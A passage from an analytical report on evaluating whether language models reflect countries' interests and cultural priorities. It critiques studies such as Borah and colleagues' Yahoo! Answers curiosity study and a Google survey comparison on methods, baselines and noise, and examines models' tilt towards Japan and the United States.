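Researchers can also estimate chance agreement by shuffling the data. Shuffling the topics tests whether the model's answers reflect general preferences, such as family over pets, while shuffling the countries tests whether they reflect anything specific to a country. In the example, comparing the model's answer for A with people in B, and its answer for B with people in A, gives 0.8 and 1.0. The average is still 0.9, so naming the country did not improve agreement.

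### How noisy human data limit the score

A model can also score lower because the human data are wrong. If A's figures came from a sample as small as the 136 questions from Germany, music's ten-point lead over business would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Business could actually rank above music, and a model that ranked them that way would score worse than one that put music first.

To estimate how much noise there is, researchers split the human sample into two random halves and correlate them. If the halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample:

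reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of the reliability is the ceiling, the correlation that a perfect prediction could be expected to reach. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. A model that scores 0.5 has then reached 58% of the ceiling. A model's own answers also vary from run to run, so Eriksson and colleagues divide each correlation by √(human reliability × model reliability). Their survey had an average ceiling of 0.90, and the correction raised the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40, so noise in the data explains little of why they were low.

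The ceiling can vary greatly within one survey. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the two human halves correlated at 0.98 on the average answer to each question, but at only 0.35 on ideological differences in the answers. One fine-tuned model matched half of the sample on ideology better than the other half did, at 0.47. This can happen because half a sample has sampling error and a model's prediction does not, so the correlation between two halves is lower than the best possible score. According to the paper, both formulas are approximate for rank correlations.

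Noise also increases distances, which makes a good model look worse than it is. Two random halves of the same population almost never match exactly. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 between two halves of a human sample on one psychological scale, compared with an average of 0.19 between people and models. The models' error was clearly larger than the noise, but a model at 0.06 would have been about as close to people as this sample could show. Results are much less stable for small groups, such as the group of 15 respondents that *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* contrasts with one of 350.

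### Baselines for a fair test

A model's score is hard to interpret without the score of a simpler method for comparison. The simplest method is to predict the world average for every country, which does not distinguish between countries. In the example, the average human profile of 40/25/25/10 has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with both A and B, higher than the model's average correlation of 0.9.

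A fair baseline for a country is the average profile of the other countries, because an average that included the country would contain part of the answer. This baseline can be hard to beat. In the human data that MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues published for nine countries, Brazilians named architecture and physical spaces less often than people in any of the other countries, yet the average profile of the other eight still correlates with Brazil's at about 0.91. A model that scored 0.9 for Brazil on such data would therefore have shown no particular knowledge of Brazil.

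Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, built this baseline into their score. They noticed that ten models, none newer than the GPT-4o generation, seemed to represent India best only because India's survey scores are close to the world average. They therefore calculated

deviation ratio = country's distance from the world average / model's distance from the country

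A ratio of 1 means the model does only as well as the world average would, and a higher ratio means it does better. The ratio was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries and highest for the United States, at 1.99. A high ratio does not necessarily show that a model adapts to different countries, since one that always answered like an American would also score very well on the United States.

A neighbouring country, such as Sweden for Norway, is often a stronger baseline than the world average. Wang averaged the answers of each country's neighbours and got a median correlation across countries of 0.55, compared with the model's 0.44. Judging by the Google search data, neighbours will probably be less useful for predicting interests than for predicting values.

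A simple regression predicts a country's answers from a few known facts. Wang's regression used region and income per person, and raised the median to 0.62. For predictions about individuals, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used three baselines in *When Synthetic Users Fail*: the most common answer overall, the most common answer in the person's country, and a regression on traits such as age and education. They fitted each baseline on one half of the respondents and tested it on the other half, so that no baseline was tested on answers used to fit it.

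Using one half of the human sample to predict the other shows how close to perfect a score can get. In Wang's data the halves had a median correlation of 0.98, so the model's correlation of 0.44 left much room for improvement. A model's error can also be compared with the differences between countries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports Kullback–Leibler divergences from 0.07 between the United States and the United Kingdom to 0.44 between Germany and Iran. A model with a divergence of 0.44 for Germany would therefore be about as far from German opinion as Iranians are.

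Predictions based on neighbours or regressions require survey data from other countries, which someone using a country persona may not have. A model that scores worse than these methods may still be useful where such data are missing. Wang thinks models could help there with exploratory rankings of countries, but only on topics where they have already done well when tested against real surveys.

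## Evidence from the questions people ask online

Only one published study appears to have tested country personas directly against a behavioural record of people's interests. Borah and colleagues released it in October 2025 and named their method CUEST, for Curiosity Evaluation across Societies. For five of the six models they tested, the topic rankings were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with the human ones. This apparent failure is hard to interpret because the human rankings also have problems. In half of the countries, the order of the leading topics may reflect how the researchers collected the questions.

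### How the study worked

People on Yahoo! Answers posted each question under a category. Borah and colleagues took 4,455 of these questions, covering 16 topics such as pets, politics, and music and entertainment. The questions came from 18 countries, ranging from 52 each for Thailand and Vietnam to 570 for the United Kingdom. Those in other languages were translated into English with Google Translate. The researchers ranked each country's topics by number of questions, assuming that people ask most about what interests them most.

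The researchers then gave six models two tasks. In the ranking task, they told each model to represent a country's cultural perspective and rank the 16 topics by how curious people there are about them. In the writing task, they told each model to assume it came from the country and write ten questions on each topic, which gave 2,880 questions per model. They averaged the results over three runs.

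The ranking prompt asked about curiosity but also told the model to consider the country's cultural values, social values and economic priorities, so a model could reasonably have ranked education above pets because education matters more. A plainer prompt, asking the model to predict which topics people post about most, might have worked better. Wedgwood and colleagues found that, on survey questions, asking models for a prediction most clearly moved their answers closer to people's.

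### What the models ranked first

The table shows each model's correlation with the human rankings, averaged over the 18 countries. The number in a Llama or Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Developer | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | −0.12 | −0.08 |
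| Qwen3 14B | Alibaba | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | −0.29 | −0.20 |

All of these correlations are weak, and chance alone could produce averages of 0.12 or more in either direction. Borah and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B's 0.17 is statistically significant, with a 4.3% probability of arising by chance, and that GPT-4o's −0.29 is not, although it is farther from zero. They seem to have used different tests for the two models. The probability they give for GPT-4o fits a test that treats its average as a single ranking of 16 topics, and on that test a correlation of 0.17 would arise by chance about half the time. The safest reading is that no model's rankings were reliably related to the human ones.

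The paper reports correlations by country only for Llama 3 8B. They were highest for Argentina, France and Brazil and negative for Mexico and the United Kingdom, with no clear pattern by region. Borah and colleagues suggest that the model did best where people's interests match their country's reputation. Argentina fits this explanation, since people there asked most about family and relationships, then about music and entertainment, and all six models ranked family first.

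The paper's other examples don't match its lists. It describes Brazilians as preferring family and entertainment too, but the Brazilian list begins with arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance. It also describes the French and Germans as favouring the arts, but doesn't list the arts among the leading topics for either country.

The models often ranked the same topic first for different countries. Llama 3 70B put family and relationships first for 16 of the 18 countries, Claude Sonnet 4 for 12 and GPT-5 for nine. Among people, that topic came first only in Argentina. When GPT-5 ranked another topic first, it often chose one that matched the country's reputation, such as the arts for France, business for Singapore and travel for Australia. Its rankings therefore suggest that it both understates differences between countries and relies on stereotypes.

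Mexico has one of the widest gaps between what the models ranked highly and what people asked about. All six models put family first and music in the top three, while people asked most about pets, then travel, then consumer electronics. But the Mexican list is based on 54 questions, an average of just over three per topic, so two or three more questions could have reordered it. Broad topics also take up fairly similar shares of Wikipedia reading around the world, which is another reason to suspect that some of the large differences between these lists are due to chance.

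### An alphabetical pattern in the human rankings

People's three highest topics, averaged over all countries, were arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance. These are also the first three of the 16 topics in alphabetical order.

The paper's appendix lists the leading topics for each country, usually three or four. In all nine countries with more than 300 questions, these topics appear in alphabetical order. India's and Australia's, for example, are arts, beauty, business and cars. The other nine countries have at most 156 questions each, and none of their lists is alphabetical. Three topics in random order have a one in six chance of being alphabetical, and four have a one in 24 chance. The chance that all nine alphabetical lists are a coincidence of random ordering is therefore less than one in two billion.

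Tied counts would explain the pattern, because sorting software often leaves tied items in their original order, which may have been alphabetical. Many topics would tie for first place if the researchers had stopped collecting after a fixed number of questions per topic. The totals are compatible with such a cap, since the United Kingdom's 570 questions average 36 per topic and India's 526 average 33. Countries with few questions would rarely have reached the cap, so their lists would not be alphabetical. But the cap is only a guess, because Borah and colleagues don't report how many questions each topic had or how they selected the questions.

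If this explanation is right, the order at the top of nine human lists does not reflect people's interests, and it lowers the models' scores. The models favoured family, music, politics, and society and culture, which come eighth, eleventh, fourteenth and fifteenth when the topics are listed alphabetically. An alphabetical human list would therefore push their correlations below zero. It would also raise the score of a model that favoured arts or beauty. Llama 3 8B, which had the highest score, placed one of those two among its leading topics for 16 countries, while GPT-4o, which had the lowest, did so for two.

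Alphabetical sorting does not explain all of the poor results. Llama 3 8B put arts first for the United Kingdom, as the human list does, and still scored below zero there. Germany is one of the countries without the alphabetical pattern, so sorting cannot explain why GPT-5 named none of the three topics Germans asked about most, although that result is based on only 136 questions.

China's human list includes "social sciences", and GPT-5's list for Indonesia includes "religion and arts", but neither is among the 16 topics. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored them.

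### What a posted question measures

Even complete counts would measure something narrower than curiosity. In *Cultures in Community Question Answering*, Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) studied about 200,000 Yahoo! Answers users from 67 countries, who had posted about 9 million questions. They cite earlier research showing that people turned to such sites when a web search had failed. People might post a question about whether to forgive a friend, but they would look up last night's football score.

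The site's rules also influenced which questions appear in the record. According to Kayes and colleagues, users lost five points for asking a question, earned two for answering one and earned ten for the best answer. The site deleted questions that nobody answered in time, so those that remained partly reflect what other users wanted to answer. An earlier study had found that 42% of questions received no answer.

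The 16 topics are also very broad. Yahoo! Answers had about 1,300 categories, and merging them hides the particular people, places and events on which countries seem to differ most. Borah and colleagues kept only topics that had questions from every country, and the resulting list has no category for sport, food or science. People and models therefore could not rank sport, even though it dominates Google's search trends in most countries that researchers have examined.

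The questions are also old, because Yahoo closed the site on 4 May 2021. The study used a copy made by the web-hosting company QuantCDN. This copy includes most questions from 2020 and 2021 and a large share of those from 2006 to 2019. At least some of the sample dates from the pandemic, since one question from Singapore is about whether the coronavirus or climate change is more dangerous. But the ranking prompt referred to what people *typically* find interesting and didn't specify a period.

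The people still using Yahoo! Answers shortly before it closed may have been unusual. The Independent reported that the home page was then promoting questions about whether the closure proved the existence of a "new world order". Kayes and colleagues found that countries with more internet users also had more Yahoo! Answers users, but their data come from 2012 and 2013. Even if each country had a proportionate number of users, those users might not be typical of its population.

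Some of the country labels are also doubtful. QuantCDN lists a joint site for the United Kingdom and Ireland, so the British sample probably includes Irish questions. It lists sites for Hong Kong and Taiwan but none for mainland China, so the 74 questions assigned to China may have come from Hong Kong.

### How people and models phrase questions

In the writing task, Borah and colleagues compared the style of the models' questions with that of people's, using four measures:

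- *Ambiguity* counts words that have several meanings or can serve as different parts of speech.
- *Rhetorical devices* include repetition, alliteration, comparisons and rhetorical questions.
- *Open-endedness* is the share of questions that begin with a word such as "why" or "how" and that a separate language model judges to have no direct answer.
- *Cohesion* averages three features of neighbouring sentences: the words they share, linking words such as "however", and their similarity in meaning.

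People's questions scored higher on ambiguity and cohesion, while the models' questions were more often open-ended. Llama 3 8B was again closest to people, with an average distance of 0.25. GPT-5 was farthest, at 0.42, and the other four models were between 0.27 and 0.29.

The standard deviation of the scores between countries was 0.0785 for people and 0.029 for models, a spread ratio of 0.37. Borah and colleagues conclude that models flatten cultural differences.

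The real flattening is probably milder than measured. Every model wrote ten questions on each topic for every country, whereas people's mix of topics varied between countries. A country where people ask mostly about computers will phrase its questions differently from one where they ask mostly about love. Chance also adds more to the differences between countries in the human questions, because some countries have only 52 of these but 160 from each model. The cohesion formula compares neighbouring sentences, so it gives no score for a one-sentence question, and people may score higher partly because they add background to their questions.

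Unlike the topic rankings, the style results show a regional pattern. The models' questions were closest in style to those of people in Western countries, which in this study means the United States, Canada, Australia and the European countries, and furthest from those of people in East Asia. Borah and colleagues see this as a sign that models lean towards the West.

Language could explain some of the difference between Western and Asian countries. The models wrote in English, as people in four of the seven Western countries mostly do, whereas Google Translate produced the English versions of questions in Chinese. Borah and colleagues warn that translation may not preserve rhetorical devices. Sample size matters too, because small samples make distances look larger, and the median Asian country had 97 questions while the median Western country had 330.

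The style and topic results can differ because they measure different abilities. In the writing task, the researchers supplied the topic, so a model could sound like a Canadian asking about cars without knowing whether Canadians care about cars. Training on English text could improve the model's phrasing even if it remained wrong about which topics interest Canadians.

People often asked about other countries, while Llama 3 8B mostly wrote neutral questions about life inside the country, such as how German families handle conflict. Someone in the United Kingdom, for example, asked how the world would have changed if Britain had won the War of 1812, and someone in Brazil asked which side others would support in a war between the United States and Russia. This difference is clear when the questions are read side by side, but none of the four measures captures it. The model's questions covered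 interesting things about Germany, which are not the same as the things Germans find interesting. The prompt included an instruction to base the questions on the model's own cultural context, which encouraged this.

### Comparison with theories of national culture

The best-known attempt to describe how national cultures differ is by Geert Hofstede, who surveyed IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s and scored countries on dimensions such as individualism and discomfort with uncertainty. Borah and colleagues took seven expected differences from Hofstede and other scholars and checked whether the questions from each country fitted them. For this they used LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories.

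People's questions matched only two of the seven. Questions from Western countries were more indulgent, as Hofstede's work predicts. The paper also counts the contrast between openness to change and attachment to tradition as a match, but this is doubtful because the appendix describes people's openness as similar everywhere. Some results contradicted the theories. Mexico and Taiwan had the most individualistic questions, although the theories predict that Asian and Latin American societies are more collectivist.

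Borah and colleagues conclude that people often depart from traditional stereotypes while models fall back on them. Their results support the claim about people better than the claim about models. Llama 3 8B matched three of the seven expectations and people matched two, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3 14B matched none. The models may still stereotype countries in other ways, as GPT-5's topic rankings suggest, but most of them did not reproduce the differences these theories describe.

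People's behavior on Yahoo! Answers did fit Hofstede's dimensions. Kayes and colleagues found that users in more individualistic countries posted more answers (a correlation of 0.46) and broke the site's rules less often (−0.48). In countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty, users posted questions at more regular times of day. These correlations don't prove that culture was the cause, and Kayes and colleagues mention that internet access may also have affected how much people contributed. But they suggest that counting words in a few dozen translated questions is too crude, and that the misfit in the newer study may be weak evidence that people have outgrown the theories.

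### Did post-training make the larger models worse?

The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, did best. Borah and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data was more diverse and because larger models go through heavier post-training, which pushes their answers towards bland, Western norms.

The study did not test this, which would require comparing models before and after post-training. All six models had already been post-trained. Size does not predict the scores well either. Qwen3 14B is a fifth of the size of Llama 3 70B but ranked topics only slightly worse, and the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are not public. If the human rankings are partly alphabetical, Llama 3 8B's lead may also come in part from its tendency to rank arts and beauty highly.

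Borah and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B with GPT-5 on two tests of cultural knowledge. In NormAd, the model reads a short scene and judges whether the behaviour in it is acceptable. When the prompt named the country, Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% correctly and GPT-5 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in 45 countries and regions, Llama 3 8B scored 64.7% and GPT-5 scored 48.3%.

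The second test, *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), gave 29 models an easy and a hard version, with very different results. In the easy version, a model picks one of four answers. In the hard version, it must judge each answer true or false and get all four right. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in the curiosity study, scored 70.2% on the easy version and 36.0% on the hard one. GPT-4o scored 88.8% and 60.4%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

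Borah and colleagues state that they used the hard version, but their prompt asked models to choose one of four letters, as in the easy version. In that format, GPT-5's score of 48.3% would be lower than the scores of all 29 models Chiu and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo's 70.1%. The two studies used different releases of the test, with 1,227 and 1,696 questions, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A technical problem, such as answers in a format the scoring program didn't recognise, seems more likely than a real loss of cultural knowledge.

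More recent results also count against the idea that the most advanced models know less about culture. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about food cultures, GPT-5.5 scored highest of 12 models, at 81.4%, compared with about 87% for people. However, none of these tests measures people's interests.

### Training a model on real questions

Borah and colleagues next tried to make the curiosity of one model, Llama 3 8B, more human by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They chose Brazil, the United Kingdom and the Philippines for low agreement between people and models, although Brazil had one of the highest topic correlations and the three countries' average was above the average for all 18.

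The training questions came from Yahoo! Answers, from Reddit forums about the three countries, or from both. Because there were few Yahoo questions, the researchers swapped words and substituted synonyms to create 1,000 examples per country. They varied three other things:

- They either retrained the whole model or trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged.
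- They either trained the model to write a question from the country or trained it to ask one in reply to a remark. GPT-4o wrote the remarks.
- They either trained a separate model for each country or one model for all three.

Combining these choices gave 24 versions. The best used an adapter, Reddit questions, remarks and all three countries. Its average topic correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.26 for prompting alone. One other version reached 0.32. The remaining 22 did worse than prompting alone, and 17 of those scored below zero. The average over all 24 was about −0.10.

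With so many versions tested, it isn't surprising that the best one scored high. If all 24 had ranked the topics at random, the best average over three countries would probably have been between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how similar the countries' lists were. None of the versions trained only on Yahoo questions scored above 0.10, even though the human rankings came from the same site. A model that learns to write the kind of question people ask evidently doesn't learn how often they ask about each topic.

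Fine-tuning had a larger effect on style, where it closed as much as half of the gap between the model and people. It also made the model ask more questions. Two volunteers reviewed replies to 70 short statements and found that the best adapter version asked a question in 75% of its replies, compared with 20% for the best fully retrained version and 0% for the original model, which was only told to be curious.

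The researchers then tested whether asking questions helps a model understand other cultures. Before answering each problem, Llama 3 8B wrote one or two questions about it and answered them itself. In another version, the fine-tuned model wrote the questions and the original model answered them. In the third test, Cultural Commonsense, models fill in missing words in sentences about customs in five countries.

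| Correct answers | NormAd | CulturalBench | Cultural Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 70.5% | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Asks itself questions first | 72.1% | 67.6% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuned model asks the questions | 71.1% | 68.2% | 56.2% |

Most of the gains are small, and they may have nothing to do with culture. Writing questions and answers gives a model more room to reason before its final answer. *Why Did Apple Fall* (2026) found that telling models to imitate curious behaviour also improved their performance on a selection of other tasks. To show that culture mattered, Borah and colleagues would have needed to compare their method with an equal amount of ordinary reasoning. They also did not measure whether the extra questions improved the topic rankings.

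### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the study, either with the same questions or newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and their successors may rank topics differently. Repeating the study would be fairly easy because Borah and colleagues have released their code and data. Counting the questions on each topic would show whether ties caused the alphabetical pattern.

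*Quriosity* is a more recent collection of 13,000 real questions that people put to search engines, to one another and to language models. The questions to language models matter because people now ask AI some of the things they are curious about. To test country personas, such a collection would need to record where each person lives. It would also need far more than 13,000 questions to cover many countries and narrower topics, since 13,000 spread over 18 countries and 16 topics would leave an average of 45 for each combination.

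## Evidence from what people and models name as important in a culture

Posted questions show what people are curious about. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues at Google instead studied what people consider important, in work released in April 2026. They compared people's own statements about what matters most in their culture with what language models mention when describing the same countries. The models described each country from the outside rather than answering as personas from it, so the study tests whether models emphasise what people in a country emphasise, not whether they can answer as those people would.

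### What people named

The human answers come from a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries. The team used the answers from nine of those countries. Respondents answered an open question about which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. Some replies were short, such as "Berlin wall" from Germany and "accents" from Brazil. Others were lists, such as a French reply that named the baguette, the beret and snails.

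Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted the replies into 11 facets of culture and an "other" category. The researchers checked 258 replies by hand and found 97% of the labels correct, although this doesn't show how many facets the model missed. Each country's profile is the share of its labels that fell into each facet. The table gives the percentages for the six largest facets.

| | Architecture and physical spaces | Customs | Cuisine | Values and beliefs | Communication | Performance and art |
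|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 32 | 18 | 11 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| France | 36 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Germany | 40 | 13 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| India | 48 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 48 | 21 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Italy | 50 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Japan | 56 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Mexico | 53 | 17 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| South Korea | 44 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| Average | 45 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

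Architecture and physical spaces came first in all nine countries, and customs came second in seven. The clearest national differences were in the smaller facets. Cuisine made up 14% of the labels in France and 1% in India, while religious rituals made up 10% in India and under 1% in South Korea. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, since a 10% share of about 500 labels has a margin of error under three percentage points.

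Sport averaged only 0.5%, and nobody in India, Italy, Japan or Mexico gave an answer that the model labelled as sport. Yet sport dominates Google's search trends in many countries, so people evidently don't consider everything they follow closely to be an important part of their culture.

The wording of the question may have raised architecture's share, because "artifacts" came first and may have made people think of things rather than habits. The facet is also very broad. When one Italian reply named the Colosseum and the volcano Vesuvius, the model classified both under architecture and physical spaces.

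### How the models described the same countries

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which date from 2024 and 2025. They started from five basic requests, such as "Tell me about" a country, and used Gemini to produce 85 versions with different grammar and purposes. Each model answered every version five times, for 425 answers per country. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed the facets in each answer, and the researchers turned these lists into profiles like the human ones.

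For GPT-4o and Claude, agreement with people was lower in countries culturally more distant from the United States, as in the early survey comparisons. Gemini showed no significant trend. Agreement was highest for GPT-4o in France, Italy and Mexico, and for Gemini in the other six countries. It was consistently lowest for Claude.

With only nine countries, one or two unusual ones can create or hide a trend. Part of this trend might also arise because the models spread their mentions far more evenly over the facets than people did, and an even profile matches some countries better than others, whatever information the models contain about them. A profile with exactly equal shares has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with France's human profile and 0.63 with Germany's, but only 0.54 with India's and 0.50 with Japan's. A model that described every country this evenly would therefore appear to represent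 France better than Japan. This can't be the whole explanation, because Italy and Mexico also score low on this calculation, at 0.53 and 0.51.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues call the models' descriptions encyclopedic and compare them to the "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for outsiders' attention to whatever is exotic or easy to consume. They argue that models neglect people's social priorities and values. The human profiles only partly support this. People themselves mostly named physical places, including tourist sites such as the Colosseum, the Borobudur temple and Seoul's 63 Building. An even split over the 11 facets would give each about 9%. People gave more than that to customs but only 7% to values.

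The even profiles may also arise because people and models answered different questions. People said what was *most important* in their culture. Only about a fifth of the models' prompts mentioned culture, many asked for everything the model knew about the country, and one was about how information on the country is gathered. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but defend it by saying that the prompts resemble what real users ask. That is a good reason to study such descriptions, but mentioning sport in reply to a request for everything about Brazil is not a mistake about what Brazilians value.

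The sorting instructions also differed. For human replies, the instructions, as printed in the paper's appendix, were to choose the *one* facet that fitted best, while for the models' answers they were to choose *every* facet present. If 100 people and a model all wrote "temples and food", the human profile could come out as 100% architecture and the model's as 50% architecture and 50% cuisine.

The researchers may not have applied the one-facet rule strictly, since some of their example replies have three or four labels. But the published percentages imply about 4,130 labels for the nine countries. If the 13 national samples were similar in size, that works out to only slightly more than one label per person.

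Counting each facet once per answer also hides emphasis. An answer with ten paragraphs on Italian architecture and one sentence on football counts equally towards both. A model whose answers are long enough to mention every facet will have an even profile, whatever the answers emphasise. The two lists of facets also differ slightly, because the list for models has "history" where the list for people has "other".

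Gemini models sorted both sets of answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted its own descriptions as well as those from other models. This could have favoured it, although the researchers reported no sign of that. A fairer comparison would put the survey's question to models prompted to answer as people from each country, limit their answers to a sentence or two, and sort all the answers with the same instructions.

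### Why the models' errors had to agree

The study's most striking result is that all three models seemed to make the same mistakes. For every country and facet, the researchers calculated

error = model's share − people's share

and then correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlations were 0.968, 0.971 and 0.977. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias that comes from similar training, and that switching to another model would hardly help.

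This conclusion doesn't follow, because both sets of errors contain the same human shares. If people's shares vary a lot between facets and the models' shares vary little, the human shares dominate the errors of both models and make them correlate. An invented example with four facets shows how strong this effect can be:

| | Buildings | Customs | Food | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
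| Model 1 | 28% | 22% | 26% | 24% |
| Model 2 | 22% | 28% | 24% | 26% |
| Error of model 1 | −32 | +2 | +16 | +14 |
| Error of model 2 | −38 | +8 | +14 | +16 |

Wherever model 1 is above 25%, model 2 is below it by the same amount, so their profiles correlate at −1. Yet their errors correlate at 0.99, because both models give buildings a much smaller share than people do.

The same reasoning applies to the real study. Suppose that each model's shares vary at random around an even split and have no relation to the other models' shares or to people's. The errors of two models would then correlate at about

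r = V / (V + s²)

where V is the variance of people's shares and s² is the variance of each model's. The standard deviation of the published human shares is about 12 percentage points, so V is 144. If the models' shares had a standard deviation of 2 points, s² would be 4 and r would be 144/148, or 0.97. Models with nothing in common except nearly even profiles could therefore produce the reported correlation.

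The models may still share biases. The researchers could check this by correlating the models' profiles with one another without subtracting people's shares. Correlating the country-specific parts would show whether the models also exaggerate the same things about the same countries.

When the researchers compared errors one facet at a time across the nine countries, the average correlation was lower, at 0.82. For events, such as festivals and weddings, it was only 0.35. These correlations have the same flaw, because they also contain the human shares. But the low correlation for events shows that the models differed in at least one respect, and the differences in their overall agreement with people suggest that the choice of model matters somewhat.

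### What models bring up when no country is named

Another way to study what models emphasise is to ask about culture without naming a country and see which one they choose. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) does this with 1,320 questions, written with help from GPT-5.1, on 66 subtopics from folklore to labour markets. A typical question is what values shape family life in a "region/place", with an instruction to be brief and choose the place. The researchers translated the questions into 24 languages and put them to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o mini then extracted the places from the answers, with 98% accuracy on a sample the researchers checked.

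Most models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, the models mentioned Japan most, about 13,300 times, followed by the United States (9,500) and India (3,900). Japan ranked first for five of the eight models and tied for first with the United States for a sixth. Even in English, where the United States counts as a home country, the models mentioned Japan more often, 2,893 times against 2,028 in 10,560 answers.

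The skew varied by topic. The United States led in geography and the economy, while Japan fell to third or fourth place in politics and history. South Korea came third in media and entertainment but rarely appeared in other topics.

The number of places the models named also depended on the language. They named an average of 157 countries or regions in English but only 41 in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. In Assamese, 83% of answers were about a home country. Models seem to name more places in languages with more text. Across the 24 languages, the number of places named correlated at 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that developers use for training.

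No one asked people these questions, and people might also pick Japan if a stranger asked them to name a place with interesting customs. The results show which examples come up most easily, but they don't show that models overestimate how much the world cares about Japan.

Which country a model favours can depend on the question. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, both now old, to name the top 100 singers, bands, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers. Most of the names came from Western countries, above all the United States, and almost none came from Asia or Africa. When asked in Chinese, the models named only slightly more Chinese musicians. Kruspe also had the models rate every country's music for qualities such as creativity and complexity, and Western countries again scored highest. An exception was "tradition", on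 which India scored relatively well.

A request for the top 100 musicians encourages a model to list the world's most famous ones, many of whom are American, while an instruction to choose a place encourages it to give a distinctive example. Kruspe points out that users may expect lists of famous musicians. But someone in Lagos who asked for the greatest singers would learn little from such a list about the music Nigerians listen to.

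*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on facts that differ between countries. It used 44 questions, such as what the emergency phone number is or when the tax year ends, in 12 languages and without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, the 32 models gave answers that are correct for the United States 50% of the time on average, compared with about 26% expected by coincidence.

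In most of these cases (17.5% of all responses), the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. In another 6.5% of all responses, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model asked in French about "the constitution" gave the date of the American one. On leisure and culture, American answers exceeded the expected rate by only 7 percentage points, compared with 23 to 30 points on language and on matters of state. The tilt towards the United States may therefore be weaker on the subjects most relevant to this report.

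Models can often give the local answer but don't unless the prompt names the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did more than 10% better when the prompt made the cultural context explicit. The country a model defaults to is therefore a poor guide to the answers it could give about another country if asked.

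### Where the tilt towards Japan grows

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when in training the tilt appears. They compared eight open models before and after post-training, using only the English questions. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, all released by 2024. The table shows the average number of mentions per model over the 1,320 questions.

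| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| France | 53 | 23 |
| Mexico | 34 | 14 |
| No usable answer | 243 | 13 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training sharply increases references to both Japan and the United States, but the evidence is much stronger for Japan. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, but mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models. The models also gave more usable answers after post-training, which raises the counts for every country. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

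To find where in training the change occurred, the researchers used OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes versions from several stages of training. The largest shift came during *supervised fine-tuning*, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 7B mentioned Japan 35 times before this step and 395 times after it. The base version gave no usable answer to almost half of the questions, but that explains only a small part of the increase. In OLMo 2 32B, mentions of Japan rose from 61 to 361. Later training raised the count for Japan in two of the four versions tested and lowered it in the other two.

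Models don't reliably answer questions before post-training, which weakens the comparison. The researchers therefore showed the models that had not been post-trained four worked examples, two of which named a country, and discarded answers that merely repeated one of those countries. To see whether the examples affected the results, they gave the same ones to three post-trained OLMo models. The counts changed, but Japan and the United States remained prominent.

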